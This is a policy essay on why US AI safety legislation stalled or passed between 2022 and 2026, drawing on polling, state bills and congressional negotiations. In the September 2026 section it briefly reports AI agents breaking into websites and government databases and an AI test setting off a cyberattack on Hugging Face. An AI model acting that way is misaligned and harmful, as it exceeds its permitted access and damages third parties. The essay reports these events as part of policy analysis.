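By the late 1970s, people interpreted nuclear power in several competing ways, and they now interpret AI in at least as many. Most of these interpretations of AI are hostile, but they suggest very different laws.

| Image of AI | How Americans respond | Laws it suggests |
|---|---|---|
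| A source of innovation | About half call promoting innovation a high priority | Subsidies, light regulation |
| A race with China | Slightly under half call competing with China a high priority | Export controls, preemption of state rules |
| A threat to jobs | 71% expect fewer jobs within 20 years | Retraining, limits on layoffs |
| Data centres next door | 72% oppose one in their community | Zoning limits, electricity pricing |
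| A threat to personal data | 71% expect their information to be less secure | Privacy and cybersecurity rules |
| A machine out of control | About 8 in 10 call human control a high priority | Testing, incident reporting, limits on development |

People also see AI as a danger to children, and internet law shows that Congress finds this concern the easiest to act on. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who uses AI to prepare her lessons, told the Associated Press that "you've got to protect kids". But this concern leads to age checks and rules for chatbots, not to tests of frontier models.

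Only the last image in the table leads directly to AI safety legislation. It polls as well as the fear for jobs, but much of the agreement is weak evidence of concern, because few people would tell an interviewer that AI should escape human control. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver in the same AP story, recalled the film *The Terminator* and said "people relate to that", but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

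The data centre has become the most politically potent image of AI, probably because it is a building in a particular place. Much of the objection is about electricity bills. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which people worried more about higher electricity costs (29 percent) and blackouts (24 percent) than about losing jobs to AI (21 percent). People also object to how much water data centres use. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that focus group participants called data centres "soulless" and that some suspected them of spying. When the pollster explained that data centres run services such as Netflix and satellite navigation, participants answered that those already worked fine.

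PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) also reports growing concern over the past year about AI's effect on the environment. Opponents of data centres and advocates of safety testing could be useful allies, but a county's ban on a data centre does not affect the model that the company then trains in another county. Schattschneider warned that bigger conflicts can draw away an audience, and the conflict over data centres may draw attention away from safety testing in this way.

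### What changes people's minds

Polls can't show whether an image of AI makes people want regulation, because people who already distrust AI may choose the image that fits their view. Experiments can test this better because researchers randomly assign the message each person sees.

In three experiments with 10,800 participants in all, news headlines that described AI as a possible catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report the experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which tested some researchers' argument that talk of human extinction distracts the public from present harms. Other headlines in the experiments described AI's present harms or stressed its benefits. Whichever headlines they read, participants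 worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the claim of distraction, at least for the few minutes a survey lasts. It is weaker evidence about legislation, because the outcome was worry, not support for a law. One doesn't necessarily lead to the other. Americans' beliefs about smoking changed a great deal in 1964, while their support for a warning label stayed about the same.

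Legislators may respond to stories about as much as to facts. In a field experiment published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Messages that told a story engaged legislators about as well as messages that offered expert information. Opening an email or following a link commits a legislator to very little, so the experiment shows how advocates can get a meeting, but not how they can win a vote.

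The clearest effect sizes come from questions that attach a price. In the Politico poll, 37 percent supported a new data centre in their area and 28 percent opposed it. Support fell to 23 percent if it would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12 percent if it would add $50. The first $5 therefore reduced support by 14 points, and the next $45 by only 11 more. Answers about hypothetical bills are an imperfect guide to how people react to real ones, but these suggest that many people object to paying anything at all for someone else's data centre.

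Opposition also depends heavily on the question. About a third of Politico's respondents took neither side. Quinnipiac University asked about an AI data centre in September 2026 and found 72 percent opposed and 21 percent in favour, leaving 7 percent on neither side. The pollsters used different wording, and opinion may have hardened between the two polls.

When pollsters set speed against caution, most people choose caution. In the Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 86 percent of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

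Support is already so high that no message can raise it much further. Advocates would therefore probably gain more from a message that makes people care enough to act on what they already believe than from one that wins the most agreement. Few experiments measure whether messages make people care more.

### From 1 percent to 91 percent

Estimates of how much Americans care about AI vary widely depending on how pollsters ask. Every month, Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem, without suggesting answers. From March to September 2026, "advancement of computers/technology" drew 1 percent or less each time, which is at most about ten people in a poll of about a thousand. In September, the government and poor leadership drew 30 percent, and the cost of living 13 percent. The other questions below were asked between July and the days after the November election.

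| Source | What respondents had to do | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Name the country's most important problem | 1% |
| Cygnal, in Mills | Choose what drove their vote | 1% |
| Daniller and colleagues | Name the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss | Under 4% |
| Gallup, in EconoTimes | Say whether data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote | 30% |
| AP-NORC, in EconoTimes | Say which issues were among the most important to their vote | 35% |
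| Quinnipiac, in EconoTimes | Say whether AI guardrails were important | 91% |

All of these can be right at once. Suppose that every voter cared about prices most, health care second and AI third. None of them would name AI if asked for their single most important issue, though all would say it matters if asked about it directly. AI ranks lower the more a question makes people choose between issues.

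Although 35 percent of respondents put AI among their most important issues, 85 percent said the same of the economy, 84 percent of the cost of living, 69 percent of health care and 64 percent of the war in Iran. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that Gallup's October survey of registered voters found the same issues at the top. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that on election day about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue facing the country and three in ten named the state of democracy.

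AI ranks low among voters' concerns partly because people expect it to hurt the country more than themselves, and harm that will fall mostly on others years from now is easy to forget when answering a poll. In Pew's February survey, 40 percent thought AI would be bad for society over the next twenty years, and 31 percent thought it would be bad for them personally. The gap is larger for work: 71 percent of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 27 percent of workers fear that technology could make their own job obsolete, according to Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*. The share of workers with that fear has risen seven points in a year, so the gap may be closing.

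An issue that scores 1 percent can still matter politically. In the same Gallup poll, abortion drew 1 percent and guns less than that, yet both have large blocs of voters who will punish a politician over them. The open question picks up issues at the top of many people's minds, but it is poor at picking up those that a minority feels strongly about. It is unclear whether AI has such a minority yet, though the Cygnal result suggests that very few of AP-NORC's 35 percent would vote against an otherwise acceptable candidate over AI.

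In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional aides, 6 percent expected AI and data centres to be among the three issues that mattered most to voters, against 93 percent for inflation and the cost of living. Legislators often misjudge what their constituents want, but their staff were about right that AI ranks low among voters' concerns.

In the local votes of November 2026, people could vote on data centres without having to choose between issues. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 ballot contests, in both Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning places. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement. By Cygnal's count, AI was the deciding issue in 1 percent of votes that day.

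A ballot measure covers a single question, so only tone matters, and a voter who dislikes data centres will vote against them even if they care very little about the issue. Candidates take positions on many issues, so any one issue affects the result only if it outweighs the others. The 41 contests can't represent the whole country, and local campaigners tend to force a vote where they expect to win. But the comparison suggests that advocates of AI safety rules would do much better wherever they could put the question to voters by itself, as Alastair Mactaggart did with privacy in California.

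### Does worry about AI hide under other names?

The 1 percent might be too low because people who worry about AI name a different problem. Someone who fears that software will replace them may tell Gallup "jobs", and someone whose electricity bill has gone up may say "the cost of living". If so, candidates could be hearing a lot about AI without recognising it.

Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, said voters in the places he worked felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", rather than angry about any one thing AI had done. Young union members in Michigan told him they were afraid of taking on debt to learn skills that AI would make worthless. When asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents to Cygnal's poll also put AI companies and data centres beside health insurers and drug makers, which people have long resented.

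Gallup's figures count against the stronger version of the argument. If fear of AI were being recorded as concern about jobs, the share naming unemployment or jobs should be high or rising. It was 3 percent in March 2026 and 1 percent in September. Corporate corruption drew less than 1 percent in September, and the environment 1 percent. The remaining categories that could include fear of AI are the cost of living and the economy in general, which drew 24 percent between them, but voters in the AP poll were thinking mainly of petrol and groceries. Some may also have had data centres in mind, but probably not many.

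The hidden worry may not help safety legislation much either. Voters angry about electricity prices want lower bills, and a law requiring companies to report dangerous failures won't lower them. Two governors who noticed the anger, Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, as Mamo pointed out. Shapiro won, but Abbott lost despite this shift.

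## When did windows for AI safety laws open between 2022 and 2026, and what passed?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI safety legislation has seemed possible in the United States during five periods. Congress has passed no AI safety law in any of them. California and New York passed the laws that exist, and two presidents used executive orders to fill part of the gap. The table shows what Kingdon's three streams contained in each period and what resulted.

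| Period | Problem | Draft | Politics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Experts' warnings about future AI | Outlines, no agreed bill | Divided Congress, willing president | Biden's executive order, revoked in 2025 |
| 2024 and 2025, in the states | The same warnings | SB 1047, then narrower bills | Friendly legislatures, cautious governors | A veto, then SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos, a model skilled at hacking | Hawley-Blumenthal bill, already public | President against binding rules | Executive order on voluntary review |
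| September 2026 | Attacks by AI agents, a resignation, a chief executive's call to slow down | At least six rival proposals | President calls the danger a hoax; election seven weeks away | Company promises; no federal law |
| Since November 2026 | The same, with fresh worries about encryption | Three stronger bills | Democrats take Congress in January; Trump keeps his veto | Undecided in early December |

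### 2023: warnings without a bill

ChatGPT had done little obvious harm, so in 2023 the concern was about future harm. In March the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed that statement.

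In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government license the most capable models. In September, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published an outline for a licensing body and for liability when AI does harm. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums that autumn with executives, researchers and campaigners. At the first, he asked who thought the government should have a role in regulating AI, and by his account everyone raised a hand.

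Raising a hand for regulation at the forum was easy because there was no bill text, so nobody had to decide which models a law would cover or who could stop a release. People later disagreed over those points. The Republican-led House went without a Speaker for three weeks in October. In May 2024, Schumer's group published its conclusions, which called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and left safety rules to the committees. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) notes that Congress had still added no guardrails three years after the forums.

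President Biden acted without Congress. In July 2023 seven companies promised him that they would test their models before release. His executive order that October used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report their training plans and safety tests for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was more computing than any known model had used. The Commerce Department also set up an AI Safety Institute to test models. President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, but the institute continued under a new name.

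In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, policy researcher Anton Leicht (2024) looks back on this period and concludes that safety advocates asked for too much too early. Rules against future dangers are easy to oppose, he argues, because they impose paperwork immediately and bring no noticeable benefit in the meantime. Advocates had also emphasized the danger that AI would help someone build a pathogen, and they lost credibility when early evidence suggested that current models added little to that danger. Leicht would have put the effort into founding and protecting bodies like the AI Safety Institute, which provoke less opposition and can speak with authority when the next window opens.

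Later events support part of this argument. The institute outlasted the order, and most of the Senate proposals of 2026 gave new powers to the department that houses it. But two states passed safety laws within about a year of Leicht's article, despite the opposition he thought SB 1047 had stirred up. Leicht also concedes that his argument depends on medium-sized harms arriving before very large ones, which would give advocates time to wait. Someone who doubts that would be right to use the early window, even if doing so made later ones less useful.

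### California and New York, 2024 and 2025

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The harms it addressed were still predictions, but California now had a complete draft law, and Democrats held large majorities in both chambers. The legislature passed the bill in August over opposition from OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

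The bill would have restricted what developers could do as well as requiring disclosures. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down completely, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost, although a small model used in a sensitive setting might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of academics for advice.

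The group's report in June 2025 recommended openness about safety practices, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener wrote much of this into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Because SB 53 still judges models by their size, Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 probably wasn't the decisive one. SB 53 dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, the ban on dangerous releases and the compulsory audits.

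New York followed a similar path in a single year. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. That version still barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

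| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (signed 2025, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers above the same computing threshold with over $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and have audited every year | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
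| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Largest penalties | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |
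| Start | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The change in penalties from SB 1047 to SB 53 greatly favored the companies. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, a first violation of SB 1047 could have brought a fine of up to $100 million, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

No accident prompted California's or New York's law, so a safety law can pass without a disaster. Baumgartner and Jones's theory fits these cases better than Kingdon's. Wiener and Bores worked through state legislatures, where AI companies had less control over the outcome than in Congress. After an earlier bill was vetoed, Wiener returned with one the governor would sign. But without a disaster the laws were mild, and both governors removed the same strong provision.

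It will take time to judge whether incident reporting in California will build demand for a stronger law. Companies send their reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is not due to publish anonymised summaries until 2027.

### Spring 2026: a model that could hack

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access to selected companies that make or maintain important software, rather than releasing it generally, so that they could fix the flaws before anyone else found them.

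A leading developer now had a working model that it considered too dangerous to release, which made the dangers harder to dismiss as science fiction than they had been in 2023. Mythos was still not a focusing event by Birkland's definition, because nobody had yet come to harm and the people most alarmed were officials and security specialists. It also had little visible effect on the polls.

Hawley and Blumenthal had already introduced a bill in September 2025 that would have the Energy Department test advanced models. But the Trump administration opposed binding federal rules and had been trying to override state rules. President Trump instead signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily let the government examine their most capable models before release.

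Trump's order provided for a review before release, which Biden's did not, but companies could refuse it. Biden's had required companies to report to the government. Either order could be revoked by the president who issued it or by a later one.

Officials settled the details in private. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that in August the White House gave a few technology companies an outline of how the review would work but published nothing. More than two dozen advocacy groups from the left and the right asked the administration to release the document, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get it. This is close to Culpepper's quiet politics, because the public favours testing but can't form a view on the review's terms without seeing them.

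### September 2026: six proposals and no law

By then AI systems had begun to do damage that outsiders could see. In July an OpenAI test set off a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. After that came more reports of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) breaking into websites and government databases.

Early in September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build AI that improves itself could lead to human extinction. Other current and former staff at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry must slow down. Altman agreed the same day and Musk added his support, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. OpenAI had already emailed congressional offices urging them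 to pass safety legislation. Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press he had never known an industry to ask for regulation like this.

The timing resembles that of thalidomide in 1962. The attack on Hugging Face did its harm in July, but the subject dominated Congress only in September, when Coxon, an insider, resigned and warned of its significance. Senate sources told the news site Semafor that the resignation was the main reason for the most promising talks. Hawley announced an investigation of the attack only after the resignation, and sent OpenAI 16 questions. The warning was arguably more of a focusing event than the attack, although it would have carried less weight without the attack.

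There were many drafts. The table combines details from two 2026 Roll Call articles, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* and *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, and from Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026).

| Proposal | Main provisions | Fate by the end of September |
|---|---|---|
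| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department tests advanced models and assesses dangers such as loss of control | Sponsors demanded a vote and didn't get one |
| Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune draft | Duty to design against catastrophic risks; government can block a release, subject to a court challenge; limits on state laws | Talks stalled before anyone introduced a bill |
| Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act | Companies must be able to shut down a rogue model | Rand Paul objected on 16 September |
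| Warner-Schatz bill | AI Safety Board sets binding standards and sees new models 45 days before release; companies report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours in urgent cases | Ted Cruz objected on 29 September |
| Obernolte-Trahan FRONTIER Act | Developers publish safety frameworks; no state laws on AI development for three years | No vote in the House |
| Lieu-Moran bill | Models must have a "kill switch"; Homeland Security can order a shutdown | No vote in the House |

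Hawley and Blumenthal had the oldest bill and could most easily explain why it mattered. In a letter to congressional leaders, they wrote that the recent hacking had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley argued that the administration was already testing some models informally and that the bill would only put "a little more process around it". He was one of very few Republicans who wanted compulsory testing, though this argument should have appealed to the party.

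The talks among Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and two Republicans, Cruz and John Thune, looked more likely to succeed. Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, and Thune, as majority leader, decided which bills came to the Senate floor. Thune and Klobuchar had taken a related bill through committee in the previous Congress. On 10 September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that they might introduce a bill within a week. A day later, Gold described renewed disagreement over how far the bill should go.

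The central idea was a duty of care, like the one in the Kids Online Safety Act. Companies would have to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but they had not settled how much power it would have. Cruz wanted independent judges to have a role.

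They also described the purpose differently. Cruz wrote of catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", while Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test models and make sure they were safe. Coxon had warned about losing control of AI, which is a different danger from a criminal asking AI for help with a weapon. A bill prompted by that warning might not have addressed it if the bill had followed Cruz's description. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted testing at the national laboratories and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

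By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Thune had been doubtful two weeks earlier, saying "we'll see" whether the bill would get "any traction". He controls the Senate's timetable and was helping to write the bill, so a shortage of floor time can't be the whole explanation.

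John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a much smaller bill that would let the companies, rather than the government, control the switch (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). He thought a broader AI law would be impossible before the election and unlikely in the weeks after it. Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once if no member objects. Paul objected, saying senators should hear from the industry and debate the rules before regulating something so widespread. Kennedy told Fox News he saw "no appetite" among Republicans for doing anything.

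Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also sought unanimous consent for his bill. Cruz objected, saying it would give the new board and the Commerce Department too much authority. Because one objection is enough to block a request, these two defeats are weak evidence of how many senators supported either measure. Requesting unanimous consent is an easy way to show voters who is blocking a bill, but it seldom passes one with real opponents.

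Republican leaders were among those opponents. On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He asked when the leaders of any industry had called for rules that could bankrupt them. Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would cost the country its lead over China. The House was due to sit for only one more week before the election. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until safeguards had passed, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, but he had already signalled that the House would not act.

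On 29 September, Trump instead met at the White House with the heads of companies including Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta, and they all signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It listed specific steps and left each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. When asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." The commitment also allowed that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

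Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for some of the largest share sales in history would put safety first. The question was reasonable, but the companies were publicly asking for regulation at the time, which makes them harder to portray as villains than the tobacco firms. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who rejected Trump's talk of a hoax, still wanted the industry to write the first draft of the rules.

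The calendar made passing a law difficult, but Congress has done it with less time before an election. In 1962 it passed the drug amendments less than three months after thalidomide reached the front page and less than a month before the midterms, but Kefauver's bill was ready and President Kennedy wanted a law. In September 2026 none of the six proposals had the support of both parties' leaders, and the president denied that the problem existed. Warner told the Associated Press that Congress acts only after "a holy heck moment", and most people would probably have said that this was one.

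California again did more. That month Newsom signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models by 2028, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither includes the kill switch required by SB 1047, which he had vetoed. The legislature's session ended in August, before Coxon's resignation, so the resignation can't have been the reason for either law. Both laws build gradually on SB 53 and bring back, in a looser form, the outside checks it left out.

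### After the midterms

The elections of 3 November changed the politics of federal legislation more than any AI incident had. Democrats won both chambers and will control them from January 2027. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, notes that they won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932.

AI decided votes only in certain local races and ballot measures, according to Hashim (2026) in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by the newsletter Transformer on 4 November. The data centre measures, spread across ten states according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), went almost entirely against the industry. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data centre capacity.

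A moratorium on that scale might slow frontier AI by making computing scarcer, but it would also slow hospitals' software, and it wouldn't require anyone to test a model. The votes matter for AI safety legislation chiefly because they show politicians of both parties that opposing an AI company is politically safe. Groups that campaigned for safety rules also did better in the elections than the industry's own groups, which is further evidence of this.

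Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in the first few months of 2027 that is stronger than the September version of the FRONTIER Act. It might require testing and government approval for the most powerful models. Hashim argues that Democrats need only four Republican senators to end debate, that defeated Republicans will feel freer to defy Trump, and that the companies will soften their opposition because they expect a Democratic president in 2028. Hashim also thinks Trump might sign such a bill because he hates losing.

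The first two steps are plausible, but the last is a guess about what Trump would do. He keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Even if all 56 Democrats in the Senate and perhaps 261 in the House voted in favor, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto, compared with four Republican senators to reach 60 votes.

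In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay, Amodei gave legislators specific proposals to work from. He called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and a government power to stop risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's leaders shape to suit themselves. The history of Philip Morris gives that suspicion some support. But if Anthropic only wanted an advantage, it would be strange for it to seek a government power to stop its own training runs.

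Congress had three serious bills by early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR goes furthest by requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model. None came from the Klobuchar talks.

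None of the three would override stronger state laws either. As of September, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years, so supporters of federal safety rules no longer think they must accept such a ban to get those rules passed. The policy stream has changed a lot in under three months. The November result probably explains most of the change, since the attacks and the warnings were already public in September.

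OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed weaknesses in encryption that their models had helped find, and the National Security Agency called for immediate upgrades to the standards. That same week, members of Congress questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang at several hearings.

Trump's own position had also shifted, but more towards White House control than towards legislation by Congress. A White House group called the SI Force told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licences would in effect write the administration's current approach into law, which suggests that companies already need the administration's approval to release their strongest models. In September Trump had claimed that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over these companies, and he now seems to be using it.

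This could help or hurt a bill. Republicans who accept that the White House approves new models have little reason to call a licensing law unthinkable. But the president can now decide each case as he likes, while under MONITOR a regulator would have to follow a statute that stays in force under the next administration. The president, who wrote that he is the only guardrail AI needs, may see no reason to sign such a bill. If the three bills lapse in January, their sponsors will be reintroducing them in a new Congress with the same president in office.

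## What closes a window for AI safety legislation?

The AI bills before Congress in December 2026 lapse in January, so their sponsors need other lawmakers to still care about AI in the spring. The economist Anthony Downs doubted that the public cares about any problem for long, and in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) he described an "issue-attention cycle". At first only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel sure the country can solve the problem if it tries. Next they learn how much money a solution would take and which habits and comforts they would have to give up. Some lose heart, others get bored, and a newer problem takes over the news. The old problem then gets public attention only occasionally, though the agencies created during the excitement usually survive.

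Downs thought this happened to problems with three features. Most people don't suffer much from them, the arrangements that cause them benefit many people or a powerful few, and they are not exciting enough to stay in the news. AI has the first two features, but the third is doubtful because new models and incidents keep making news.

The polls don't show a cycle either, because concern about AI has been level since 2023 and its salience has stayed low. But attention in Congress rose and fell, once around Schumer's forums in 2023 and again in September 2026. A window can therefore close without a change in public opinion.

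### Kingdon's reasons, tried on AI

Kingdon listed several reasons why a window closes. People may feel they have dealt with the problem, or they may not want to spend more time on it after failing to solve it. The event that opened the window may fade. The people in office may change, or nobody may have a workable proposal.

A partial measure can satisfy lawmakers for decades, as the cigarette label of 1965 did. The commitment AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 seems to have had a much shorter effect. It gave Republican leaders something to point to before the election, but three stronger bills were circulating ten weeks later. The state laws may have done more to relieve the pressure. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) suspected early in the year that many Democrats in Congress were content to wait because they expected no federal law better than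 California's and New York's. Leicht argues that they could hardly admit this, because it would mean letting two governors run national AI policy. This is a guess about motives, but it fits how little Congress did before September.

Failure has discouraged people less than Kingdon's account would suggest. Scott Wiener returned a year after a veto with a bill that became law, and opponents of state rules have been just as persistent.

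The effect of events fading from public attention is harder to judge. The talks that Coxon's resignation had sped up stalled within three weeks. But AI incidents have lately been weeks apart, whereas reactor accidents were years apart, so another prompt for legislation may come soon, though there is a risk that people get used to the incidents.

A change of officeholders has done the most visible damage to the prospects for AI safety legislation. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office, and three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The lack of a proposal also mattered in 2023, and having six competing drafts in September 2026 was not much better.

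Kingdon's list makes closing sound like something that mostly just happens. In the case of AI, people have also worked hard at it.

### Overriding the states

AI safety laws have passed in the states, so opponents of these laws have repeatedly tried since 2025 to take the decision away from the states.

| Date | Vehicle | What it would do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Budget bill | Stop states enforcing most AI laws for ten years | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
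| November and December 2025 | Annual defence bill | Bar many state AI laws | Leaders left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Sue states and withhold some federal money | Signed; opponents dispute its legal force |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Ask Congress to stop states regulating AI development | No law by early December |
| June 2026 | Obernolte-Trahan draft | Bar state laws on AI development for three years, with some federal safety duties | No vote; Trahan's later version drops the bar |

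The first attempt to ban state AI regulation for ten years passed the House as part of the budget bill, by 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was in the bill and would have voted no. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money so that it would qualify for a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version and then abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted to strike the ban, and only Thom Tillis voted to keep it.

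The 99 to 1 vote overstates the opposition, because the ban was going to lose once Blackburn withdrew her support, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Still, the episode is close to a textbook case of quiet politics, since the ban did well while few people knew about it and lost support once governors, parents' groups and musicians found out.

Supporters then tried to use the annual defence bill and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened those states' broadband funds. Leicht calls the order a victory inside the Republican coalition rather than a complete policy victory, since even its supporters described it as a stopgap until Congress acted.

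A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Only Congress can, or an agency using power Congress has given it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, denies that any agency has that power over AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the order.

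The threat did not stop the states most likely to act. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Newsom signed two more AI laws the following September. The threat may have worked better on Republicans. In February 2026 the White House told legislators in Utah that it opposed an AI transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, and the bill failed.

The March 2026 framework asked Congress to leave states free to protect children, decide where data centres go and choose what their own agencies buy. It would have barred states from regulating how companies develop AI, and it opposed creating a new federal regulator. Together these would have left frontier AI with almost no regulator. The June draft offered more in exchange for preempting state laws, but a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)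 said it did too little about "dangers of advanced AI".

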